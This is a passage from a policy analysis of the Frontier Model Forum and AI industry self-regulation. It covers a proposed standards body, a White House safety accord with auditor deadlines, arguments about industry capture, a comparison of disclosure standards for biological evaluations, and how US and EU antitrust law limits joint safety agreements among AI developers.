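| Who would check a company | Nobody | The body's technical experts | Probably outside auditors that it certifies |
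| What a company risks by refusing | No published penalty | Eventually, losing the right to deploy in the United States | Undecided |

Losing federal oversight changes the plan more than the continued comparison with FINRA suggests. FINRA can fine, suspend and expel brokerage firms, and expulsion hurts because US law generally requires a firm that deals with the public to belong. A company doesn't need to belong to the Standards Authority to release a model, so one facing a penalty could leave unless a government, an insurer or large customers insisted on membership.

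The Authority could still add outside auditors and a common standard for reporting incidents, both of which the Forum lacks. If the Authority certifies auditors, they would have to decide whether a company met a standard. They can't do that with a word like "meaningfully", so the Authority would have to define such terms more exactly or choose auditors willing to do so. A common reporting standard could produce comparable records from different companies. If the Authority published them, researchers would have something closer to the emissions data that made the Responsible Care studies possible.

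Stan reported that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the body would have. It is also unclear whether auditors would have a right to see a company's strongest models, whether the public would see their findings, and who would sit on the board. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that developers paying their own evaluators would resemble banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has. The article recommends going further, so that no industry money funds the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

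The companies also have not explained how the new body would relate to the Forum. It might adopt the Forum's readings and have auditors check compliance with them, or write its own and leave the Forum to share information. Reports named three of the Forum's four founders as planning the new body, but not Microsoft. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and objects that they would decide who writes the rules.

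### The White House accord

A voluntary accord with President Trump may bring in outside auditors sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it at the end of September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI instead of SpaceX, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

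The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets it out:

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
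| Internal minimum requirements for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members, as a goal only | End of January 2027 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six signatories, were also on the Forum's member list in June. The other two, Nvidia and SpaceX, do not belong to the Forum, so the accord covers one developer, xAI, that has never had to meet the Forum's admission criteria. Amazon and Microsoft are Forum members but did not sign, so they have made no promise under the accord to hire an auditor.

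These commitments are easier to check than most of the Forum's readings, because they require each company to hire an auditor by December 31. But the schedule sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal to each company, so an audit will verify very little if the company's standard is lenient.

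An auditor could use the Forum's readings as a standard that the company didn't write alone, and check whether the company's tests and safeguards match what the Forum's reports describe. The company's board would hear of any mismatch, so ignoring a reading would have a consequence, which the Forum has never imposed. Audits would also show how many of the readings are too vague to check. The Standards Authority might eventually supply stricter criteria, but on the reported timetable the six companies may well choose their auditors before the Authority exists to certify any.

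## Whether members' interests shape the readings

An auditor who used the Forum's readings under the White House accord would be checking companies against definitions that some of those companies helped write. The six developers behind the Forum save money when a definition is easy to satisfy. They may still have written the definitions in good faith, but anyone who uses one has to judge how much this interest affected the wording.

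### Capture, conflicts of interest and reliance

Capture is the steering of rules, or of their meaning, towards the interests of the companies they should restrain. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and does so because industry influenced the people who made it. A rule that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest.

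Suppose a state official is writing guidance on when a model gives a novice "significant" help, and she asks the Forum for advice. The Forum has a conflict of interest because the guidance will affect its members, but she knows who funds it and can allow for that. She may also need to know how long it takes to elicit a model's full capabilities. For that she probably has to rely on the developers, since few others have run enough tests, and their answer may be accurate. Capture occurs only if the companies' influence leads her to write guidance that protects the public less well. Her reliance makes capture more likely and harder to notice, because she needs the companies' expertise and would struggle to tell when they had slanted an answer.

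The Forum itself can't be captured in the classic sense, because it was never a public regulator and its members steer it openly, having created it. In the model that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, an industry turns a public regulator to its own purposes, typically to keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues explain that later scholars widened the idea to include companies that lobby for weaker rules. With the Forum, the danger arises when a public body adopts one of its definitions without checking whom the definition favours. Wei and colleagues call this indirect capture, in which companies influence a private organisation that does some of a regulator's work, and that organisation then influences policy.

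### The argument from interest

The case against trusting the Forum's readings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Members gain from some meanings more than from others.
2. Members control the text.
3. Outsiders rely on the text.
4. So the meanings that outsiders rely on drift towards members' interests.

Members gain from some loose readings and some strict ones. A loose reading saves effort. If testing "before deployment" can overlap with a limited release, for example, a company can start selling its model weeks earlier. A strict reading can also help members, because its costs fall more heavily on smaller rivals. In an invented example, a full capability assessment that costs $5 million would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% from one that earns $50 million. Open-weight developers would struggle to comply with any reading that made monitoring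 compulsory, but not all members would gain from such a reading, because Meta has published the weights of its Llama models.

It is too easy to accuse members of shaping the readings to suit their interests, because a critic can explain every loose reading as laziness and every strict one as an attack on competitors. Even the multilingual brief, which asks developers for a lot of extra testing, could be explained this way, since the testing would cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. To test the argument, the critic has to say in advance which interest should prevail and what reading it would produce.

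A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, more specifically, that large companies may want regulation to copy what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. If so, the Forum's readings should closely match members' existing practice, and many do, including the biosafety threshold. But a group honestly trying to record good practice would produce the same match, so the match alone doesn't show that members' interests shaped the readings.

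The second premise is mostly sound, since members fill the board and outsiders have no vote. But outside experts do take part in discussions, and one brief provides rare evidence of what happens when they disagree. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out which details of a biological test a developer should publish. In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to disclose publicly how they had enhanced a model's abilities for testing. Because there was "not sufficient consensus", the Forum reserved those details for trusted networks.

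The Forum's rule was that information should circulate more widely only when there was high confidence that this would do no harm, so any serious disagreement would be settled in favour of secrecy. A few sincere doubters could therefore produce the result a company might have wanted, without anyone arguing for its interests.

The third premise is currently the weakest. No public authority is known to have adopted a Forum definition, and California's law only requires developers to describe how they use industry best practices. The danger is mainly that officials may adopt the Forum's definitions later.

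### How industry influences officials

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly about US policy, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the control of information in 9. In agenda-setting, companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, or supply the default standards and measurements.

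The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but Wei and colleagues count speaking at public hearings as advocacy, which would include Meserole's testimony to Congress. Agenda-setting better describes most of the Forum's work. A ready-made definition saves an official from writing one, and it looks safer to use if the whole industry seems to agree on it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues, "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus". The Forum presents its biological and cyber thresholds as industry consensus.

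Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

These findings are dated because the interviews took place when no American rules for general-purpose AI were in force, before the Seoul commitments and more than a year before California enacted SB 53. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of such models, so the companies' own account of their motives is missing. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel of influence important, not how much it changed any policy.

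By September 2026, the debate had moved on to whether AI companies should regulate themselves. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) used the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations could not replace public oversight, though he accepted that they could have a narrow role. He wanted to avoid "locking in a system that benefits a few incumbent players and their investors". An article in Lawfare drew a more hopeful lesson from finance and recommended self-regulatory bodies under federal supervision.

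Both positions allow the Forum's definitions to serve as a first draft that a public authority could change. The White House accord offers less protection. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that has to write its own minimum standards may well take a definition from the Forum. If the White House accepts those standards, it will in effect accept the Forum's definition without deciding whether it is a good one.

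### A comparison with an outside standard

If members' interests shape the Forum's readings, its texts should differ in predictable ways from what outsiders write on the same subject. Reporting is a good subject for checking this because members' interests mostly favor less disclosure. Describing a test takes little work once a company has run it, so a demanding reporting rule would do little to burden members' smaller rivals. But it could expose members' own weak methods and awkward results. If these interests shape its readings, the Forum would ask for less disclosure than outsiders do, and the gap would be widest where disclosure would embarrass a company without helping an attacker.

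The Forum's March 2025 brief sorts information about biological evaluations into three tiers. Developers should publish the first and share the second only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. The third is for those who have to guard against the risk, usually the developer itself and sometimes a government agency. The Forum's main reason for these limits is that a detailed report could help an attacker or alert one to a possibility. The Forum gives the same reason in its *AI-Bio Workstream* for being careful about what it publishes on biology.

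The outside standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025. It lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. None of the eight authors lists a developer as an employer. One was independent, and the others worked at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI, and Stanford.

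They consulted 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and removed or adapted criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. They also cite the Forum's publications, for instance on the dangers of disclosing too much. Some of their employers have interests too. METR, for example, tests AI models and could get more work if demand for outside scrutiny grew.

The two documents overlap only on benchmarks; the Forum's tiers also cover red-teaming and trials with human participants. The criteria for a benchmark are as follows.

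| Subject | The Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The danger in question | Research question and general field in public, full threat model for trusted networks | Type of attacker, route of misuse and capability of concern, in public |
| Sample question | One, without hazardous details | One with a sample answer, without hazardous details |
| Size of the test | Whether it has one question or a series | Number of questions |
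| Grading | Enough about the analysis for readers to assess the results critically | Origin of the answer key, identity of the graders and how far they agreed |
| Model | Which models, with exceptions for dangerous results | Exact version, its relation to the released model, and the safeguards in place |
| Ways of bringing out its abilities | Details for trusted networks, though hours spent and general principles may be public | A public list, with much more detail for full credit |
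| Scores | Full results for public benchmarks, a summary for private ones | Suitable statistics, margin of error and number of runs for every test |
| Human comparison | Participants' expertise and performance | The same, plus their number and recruitment, or a reason for having no comparison |
| Score that would cause concern | No item | The score, and whether the developer chose it before the test |
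| Time to study the results before release | No item | The length of time |
| Disagreements about the results | No item | Any notable ones |

The documents have much in common. The Frontier Model Forum, too, wants companies to publish the limitations of their studies, including biased data and samples too small to detect an effect. It also reports some experts' view that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum probably would not have included either point if it cared only about its members' convenience.

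Safety explains several of the differences, since a precise account of how testers brought out a model's abilities could help an attacker do the same. The two texts come closest to contradicting each other on fine-tuning. The Forum would keep private the specific data that improved a model's performance on a biology benchmark, while STREAM gives full credit only if the developer describes the data it used to fine-tune a model for testing.

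McCaslin and colleagues address this problem by letting a company leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. The Forum allows companies to share details with government agencies but doesn't ask for a public statement from anyone who has seen them. This omission matters most when a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the Forum then lets researchers keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general points such as the overall risk level. The public has to trust the developer's account of the most dangerous models. A short statement from an outside body would give the public more evidence and reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

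Safety doesn't explain the last three rows of the table. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a company spent four days studying its results, or that one of its virologists disagreed with the conclusion, but either fact could embarrass the company. STREAM has five criteria for how a developer interprets its results. A report limited to what the Forum's public tier includes would satisfy at most one of them, which is to state an overall conclusion and connect it to the evidence. It could omit what would prove the conclusion wrong, what the developer expects of models in the near future, how long it took to study the results, and who disagreed. The public tier therefore falls well short of STREAM where the argument from interest predicts it would.

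The Forum is open about one commercial motive. It cites proprietary concerns, alongside security, as a reason to keep custom-made benchmarks and training data out of public reports. But McCaslin and colleagues, who are outsiders, make much the same concession when they say that their standard should not force companies to reveal proprietary methods.

### Other explanations for the gap

The Forum was sorting information by how dangerous it is, so it might have overlooked a harmless item such as the time spent on analysis. This is only a partial excuse, because the public tier does include other harmless items. The Forum also wrote five months before STREAM, but STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, a co-author, had developed in 2024 for analysing companies' test reports, so criticism of those reports was already available. STREAM is a useful comparison but not a neutral midpoint,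 because outsiders don't bear the burden or embarrassment of disclosure and may ask for too much.

A single pair of documents also can't show drift, which is a change over time. The Frontier Model Forum had listed no revision of the tiers by the end of July 2026. The table's eleven rows are not independent evidence, since one drafter's taste for brevity could account for many of them. More pairs would help if someone chose them before reading the texts. Like the tiers, the Forum's report on third-party assessments is consistent with members' interests shaping the readings, because it accepts company employees as assessors where the AI Evaluator Forum would exclude them. The multilingual brief is a counterexample, at least if the interest is saving effort.

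At least one member had promised to publish more than the six members recommended together. McCaslin and colleagues record that OpenAI had promised to publish its reasoning for each decision to deploy a model, while the Forum recommended leaving detailed interpretation of risk to trusted networks. The three members' model reports compared in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* also differed in the details they gave.

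A group that needs everyone's agreement can produce a weaker text than most of its members would write alone. Suppose each of six companies has an 80% chance of accepting a proposed disclosure, and they decide independently. All six will accept it only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). In that case, the finished text reflects the most reluctant company on each point, even if nobody set out to weaken it. It is unknown whether this happened at the Forum.

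Early drafts would be much better evidence. If a biologist had proposed that developers disclose how long they studied their results, and a member company had deleted that line, that would nearly prove that members' interests shaped this brief. If nobody had proposed it, the charge of self-interest would look much weaker.

### What members could reply

Members can fairly answer that they know more about frontier models than anyone else. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and presents voluntary initiatives as a way to use AI companies' expertise and resources. It makes recommendations to the Forum, among others. Wei and colleagues likewise consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a field as technical as AI.

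This justifies consulting companies, but not letting them control the text. McCaslin and colleagues took advice from company experts and made the final decisions themselves. They then had five people score two recent model reports using a late draft, and clarified the wording in response. Outsiders would find such work harder where the evidence is confidential, as with unpatched jailbreaks. Yet even the Forum's jailbreak scale, which grew out of one member's draft, resembles what Hayum, working at a think tank, had already proposed.

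Members also suffer when something goes wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and a real attack would do far more damage to the company responsible. Each member therefore has a selfish reason to want definitions that cover dangerous models. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model that could contribute to a disaster costing $5 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save the public $5 billion on average but the company at most $0.5 billion, so on purely financial grounds the company would refuse it. Fear of disaster also does little to encourage candour, because a company that wants to avoid an attack may still prefer not to reveal that it rushed its analysis.

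The members' best reply may be that without the Forum there would be no shared meanings. That was nearly true in late 2023, and even a flawed common definition gave critics something specific to dispute. It is less true now, because the EU code defines many terms, McCaslin and colleagues have written a reporting standard, and FAR.AI has proposed a minimum for safeguards. An early definition can also make a better one harder to adopt once companies have built their tests around it and officials are used to it.

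An official can still use the Forum's work by comparing each definition with one from outside the industry and asking the Forum to justify any difference that safety doesn't explain. For the reporting tiers, the official would ask why a developer shouldn't have to say how long it studied its results before releasing the model.

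## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Self-interest is one explanation for the loose wording of the Forum's interpretations. Another is antitrust law, which restricts what the Forum's members may agree on because they compete with one another. A joint promise to keep every dangerous model off the market would be the firmest possible interpretation of the Seoul commitments, but also the one most likely to lead to an antitrust case against the members.

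### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw most business contracts. The Supreme Court has therefore read Section 1 since 1911 as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement, so a company that decides alone to delay a model has not broken section 1, even if its rivals then decide separately to do the same. But courts can infer an agreement from the circumstances, even if nobody signed anything.

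Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it was harmless or well meant.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Most of these cases fail at the first step, so the choice between the two tests often decides who wins.

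A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its losses and can recover the whole sum from any one defendant. For example, if an illegal two-month delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, their $50 million in losses would become $150 million in damages, fifty times the Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year.

### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether competitors could justify a restraint of trade as a way to protect public safety. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that could kill people.

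The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason does not support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

The usual argument for companies to slow AI development together is uncomfortably similar. It holds that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a panel of antitrust experts. One respondent warned against letting agencies weigh other benefits against lost competition. The respondent wrote that the 1978 decision arguably forbids this and that the agencies lack the expertise.

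Companies can still cite safety if they connect it to competition. For example, buyers can't easily tell which model resists jailbreaks, and a common test would help them choose. This argument is a good defence of a shared test, but it is a poor defence of a shared ban because a ban reduces buyers' choices.

### The boiler letter

The closest precedent for the Forum interpreting a safety term is the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), which concerned a letter in which a private body interpreted its own safety code.

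The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, published over 400 codes and standards. These were advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code. That code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible point of the gauge glass, because a boiler that runs low on water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a version that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer.

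John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president signed it.

ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write. By treating his reply as "unofficial", he avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

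According to the reply, a device with a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level during the delay. This reasoning was wrong, because a device mounted high enough on the boiler would still stop the fuel in time. But M&M's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. In its June reply, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to meet resistance from customers. After the Wall Street Journal wrote about the case in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover James's part in the original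 letter, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly.

James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial began, it had sold everything it owned for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

A jury found ASME liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority replied that Hardin had "apparent authority" because outsiders reasonably believed that he spoke for ASME, and that the letter did its damage because it carried ASME's reputation. If a standards body were liable only for what it had approved, it could avoid liability by deliberately not finding out what its committees were doing. In dissent, Justice Powell pointed out that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code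 alone, and now faced crippling damages over a single fraudulent reply.

The decision does not make it illegal to interpret a safety code. The majority noted that nobody had asked it to judge a good-faith interpretation with reasonable health or safety grounds. ASME lost because of a competitor's concealed part in the letter, a weak technical argument, and M&M's use of the letter.

The Forum should worry about the first of these. It is well known that developers control the Forum, but outsiders can't see which company drafted which sentence. ASME's experience also shows that a complaints procedure does little good if the person complained about takes part in it.

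### The packed meeting

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a vote on a model electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed that the code allow its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its 1980 annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

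The association found that the steel makers had got around its rules without breaking them, and let the result stand. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, to be trebled. Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved, claimed the immunity that antitrust law gives to lobbying the government, arguing that governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body and many of its members had an economic interest in restraining competition.

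The Court also said that private safety standards are good for competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a stake in the result from biasing it. AI developers already hold every seat on the Forum's board, so they would not need to pack a vote. A small developer whose safeguards the Forum left out of its definitions would be in much the same position as the plastic company, except that it would have no meeting to attend.

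### Three things the Forum might do

No court has ruled on a safety reading by AI developers, so the table's entries are inferences from the older cases.

| Act | Likely test | Nearest precedent | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a description of members' practice | Effects | *Schachar* (1989), on a medical association's opinion | Exchanging prices or launch plans while drafting it |
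| Agreeing to hold back any model above a shared threshold | Possibly condemned outright | *Professional Engineers* | A penalty for members that release anyway |
| Rating a rival's safeguard as failed | Effects | *Hydrolevel* | Using the rating to win the rival's customers |

Publishing a description carries the least antitrust risk, because it leaves every company free to do something else and competitors outside the Forum can read it too. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology*, doctors sued an association that had called a type of eye surgery experimental. A federal appeals court found no restraint of trade, because the association had only stated an opinion and left its members free to perform the operation. The same reasoning should protect most of the Forum's briefs.

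Agreeing to hold back models carries the most legal risk, because it limits what competitors sell. Judges hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright, so a court might still weigh its effects, but the companies would then need a justification other than that competition is dangerous. Agreements about the pace of technology have led to lawsuits before. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them, and the companies settled. That delay allegedly made the public less safe, whereas AI developers would be delaying for the sake of safety. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* might still not accept that difference as a defence.

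A lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 may test this. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, and want to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The alleged agreement took shape mostly on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it.

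Supporting an idea in public is weak evidence of a binding deal, and the court may find that no deal existed. The suit, as reported, does not concern a Forum document. But a Forum text that committed all its members to one threshold would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

Under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds. Because these can differ, the arrangement is legally safer but hard to check. More uniform thresholds would make companies easier to compare, but would also come closer to a common limit on what they sell. In 2025 the Forum doubted that developers could keep to a fixed baseline without an industry-wide or international agreement. Such an industry-wide agreement would bring them under section 1. If a legislature imposed the same threshold by law, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and the plaintiffs themselves accept that companies may ask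 Congress to act.

The legal risk of rating a rival's safeguard depends on who does the rating. If one company tests a competitor's model and publishes its own opinion, section 1 does not apply, although the competitor could sue over false statements. If a rival's engineers did the scoring and the Forum issued the rating under its own name, the case would resemble *Hydrolevel*, and the Forum could be liable even if its staff knew nothing of a scheme. A careful rating with published evidence probably falls within the question the Court left open. Using assessors from outside the industry would reduce the risk further.

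Companies can more safely report a rival's failed safeguard to the government. The immunity that Allied Tube claimed does protect genuine requests to public officials, even when the competitor making them hopes to profit. If an Amazon employee reported the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to US officials, which remains unconfirmed, antitrust law probably protected that report better than it would have protected the same accusation in a Forum publication.

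### Partial protection for standards bodies

After *Hydrolevel*, any standards body could face triple damages for the actions of one corrupt committee member. Congress reduced this risk in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work by its effects and can't condemn it outright. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages.

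The Act covers "interpreting" a standard as well as writing one, so a letter like Hardin's could fall within it. But the protection applies to the organisation, not the companies taking part, and it excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercial information that the standard doesn't require.

As it now operates, the Forum is unlikely to qualify for the Act's protection, which covers only bodies whose procedures have the five features of an open process. The Forum lacks most of them. INCITS, whose frontier AI project the Forum's director has endorsed, is much more likely to qualify because ANSI accredits its procedures. If INCITS adopted the Forum's definitions, the Act would probably protect INCITS, but Anthropic, Google and the other Forum members would still have to answer for their own conduct.

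Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and companies that break this rule face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors), a standard normally raises no problem if any competitor in the affected markets can take part in setting the standard, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms.

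The Forum satisfies the last two conditions, since its published readings are free and voluntary. It fails the first because of its membership criteria, and it publishes too little about its procedure to satisfy the second. That doesn't make its readings illegal, but members would have to assess the actual effects on competition themselves. Under the guidelines, a closed group can reduce the harm by keeping outsiders informed and consulting them as the work proceeds. The late comment period on the jailbreak framework does some of this.

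The same guidelines treat some joint sustainability standards leniently, on matters such as pollution and animal welfare. Their list of sustainability goals is open-ended, but it would be hard to argue that it covers preventing AI-assisted weapons. An agreement to withhold models would more likely depend on the treaty's general exception. The companies would have to prove that the agreement improved products or promoted technical progress, that consumers received a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction was indispensable, and that real competition remained. This exception still gives companies more room to defend an agreement on safety grounds than *Professional Engineers* does.

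### American guidance and the campaign for an exemption

When the Forum launched, companies could still consult guidelines from 2000 on how US officials would judge cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included what Pillsbury, a law firm, calls "antitrust safety zones", where collaboration carried little risk. The general zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market, and no zone covered agreements that courts condemn outright. The Forum's members probably had too much of the market to benefit, so when the guidelines were withdrawn, they mainly lost a way to analyze their cooperation rather than protection for it.

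In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson says this left "millions of businesses in the dark". The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They took comments until 24 April and asked specifically about information and data sharing. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

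Some people want Congress to go further and exempt AI safety work from antitrust law. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

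The debate intensified after Amodei's essay, in which he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give an exemption to companies this powerful, Huamani reports. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

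Later the request looked broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for conversations would let companies compare their tests and worries while each still decided for itself when to release a model, whereas this exemption would permit the riskiest of the three acts.

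Critics on the left were no friendlier to the request than the administration was. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues more calmly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection.

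The experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November mostly agreed with him. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance would help. Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber published selected answers without names or a count, so they show the range of expert opinion better than they show how many experts held each view.

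A letter would suit the Forum because it could describe one activity exactly, such as having outside assessors rate jailbreaks of members' models. It would not bind a court or stop private plaintiffs from suing. The list of the Forum's publications up to July 2026 mentions no such letter.

### Has legal caution limited what members share?

Lawyers helped decide what members may tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and counsel to define the scope of the March 2025 information-sharing agreement and establish "necessary legal protections". It calls the result "narrowly scoped". The agreement came twenty months after the Forum's launch, although sharing information was part of its mandate from the start.

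The three categories are vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The public description does not mention prices, release dates, or what a company plans to do about a dangerous capability. Antitrust lawyers worry most about this kind of information because competitors could use it to coordinate. It is reasonable to infer that the lawyers kept it out, though companies also have commercial reasons to hide their launch plans from rivals.

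One of the Forum's examples of a threat is "cyber-threat indicators", and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" for cybersecurity purposes. The Forum's drafters may have chosen the phrase with that exemption in mind, or may simply have used a common term. The exemption would not obviously cover a finding that a model can help with a biological weapon. Congress also let the Act lapse for several weeks in 2025 before extending it.

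Members have shared sensitive material despite legal caution. The agreement allows them to warn each other about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, even though rivals also learn something about a future product from the warning. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had used the agreement to develop documents on how models should handle dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum said that its systems were "ensuring antitrust compliance" but did not explain how.

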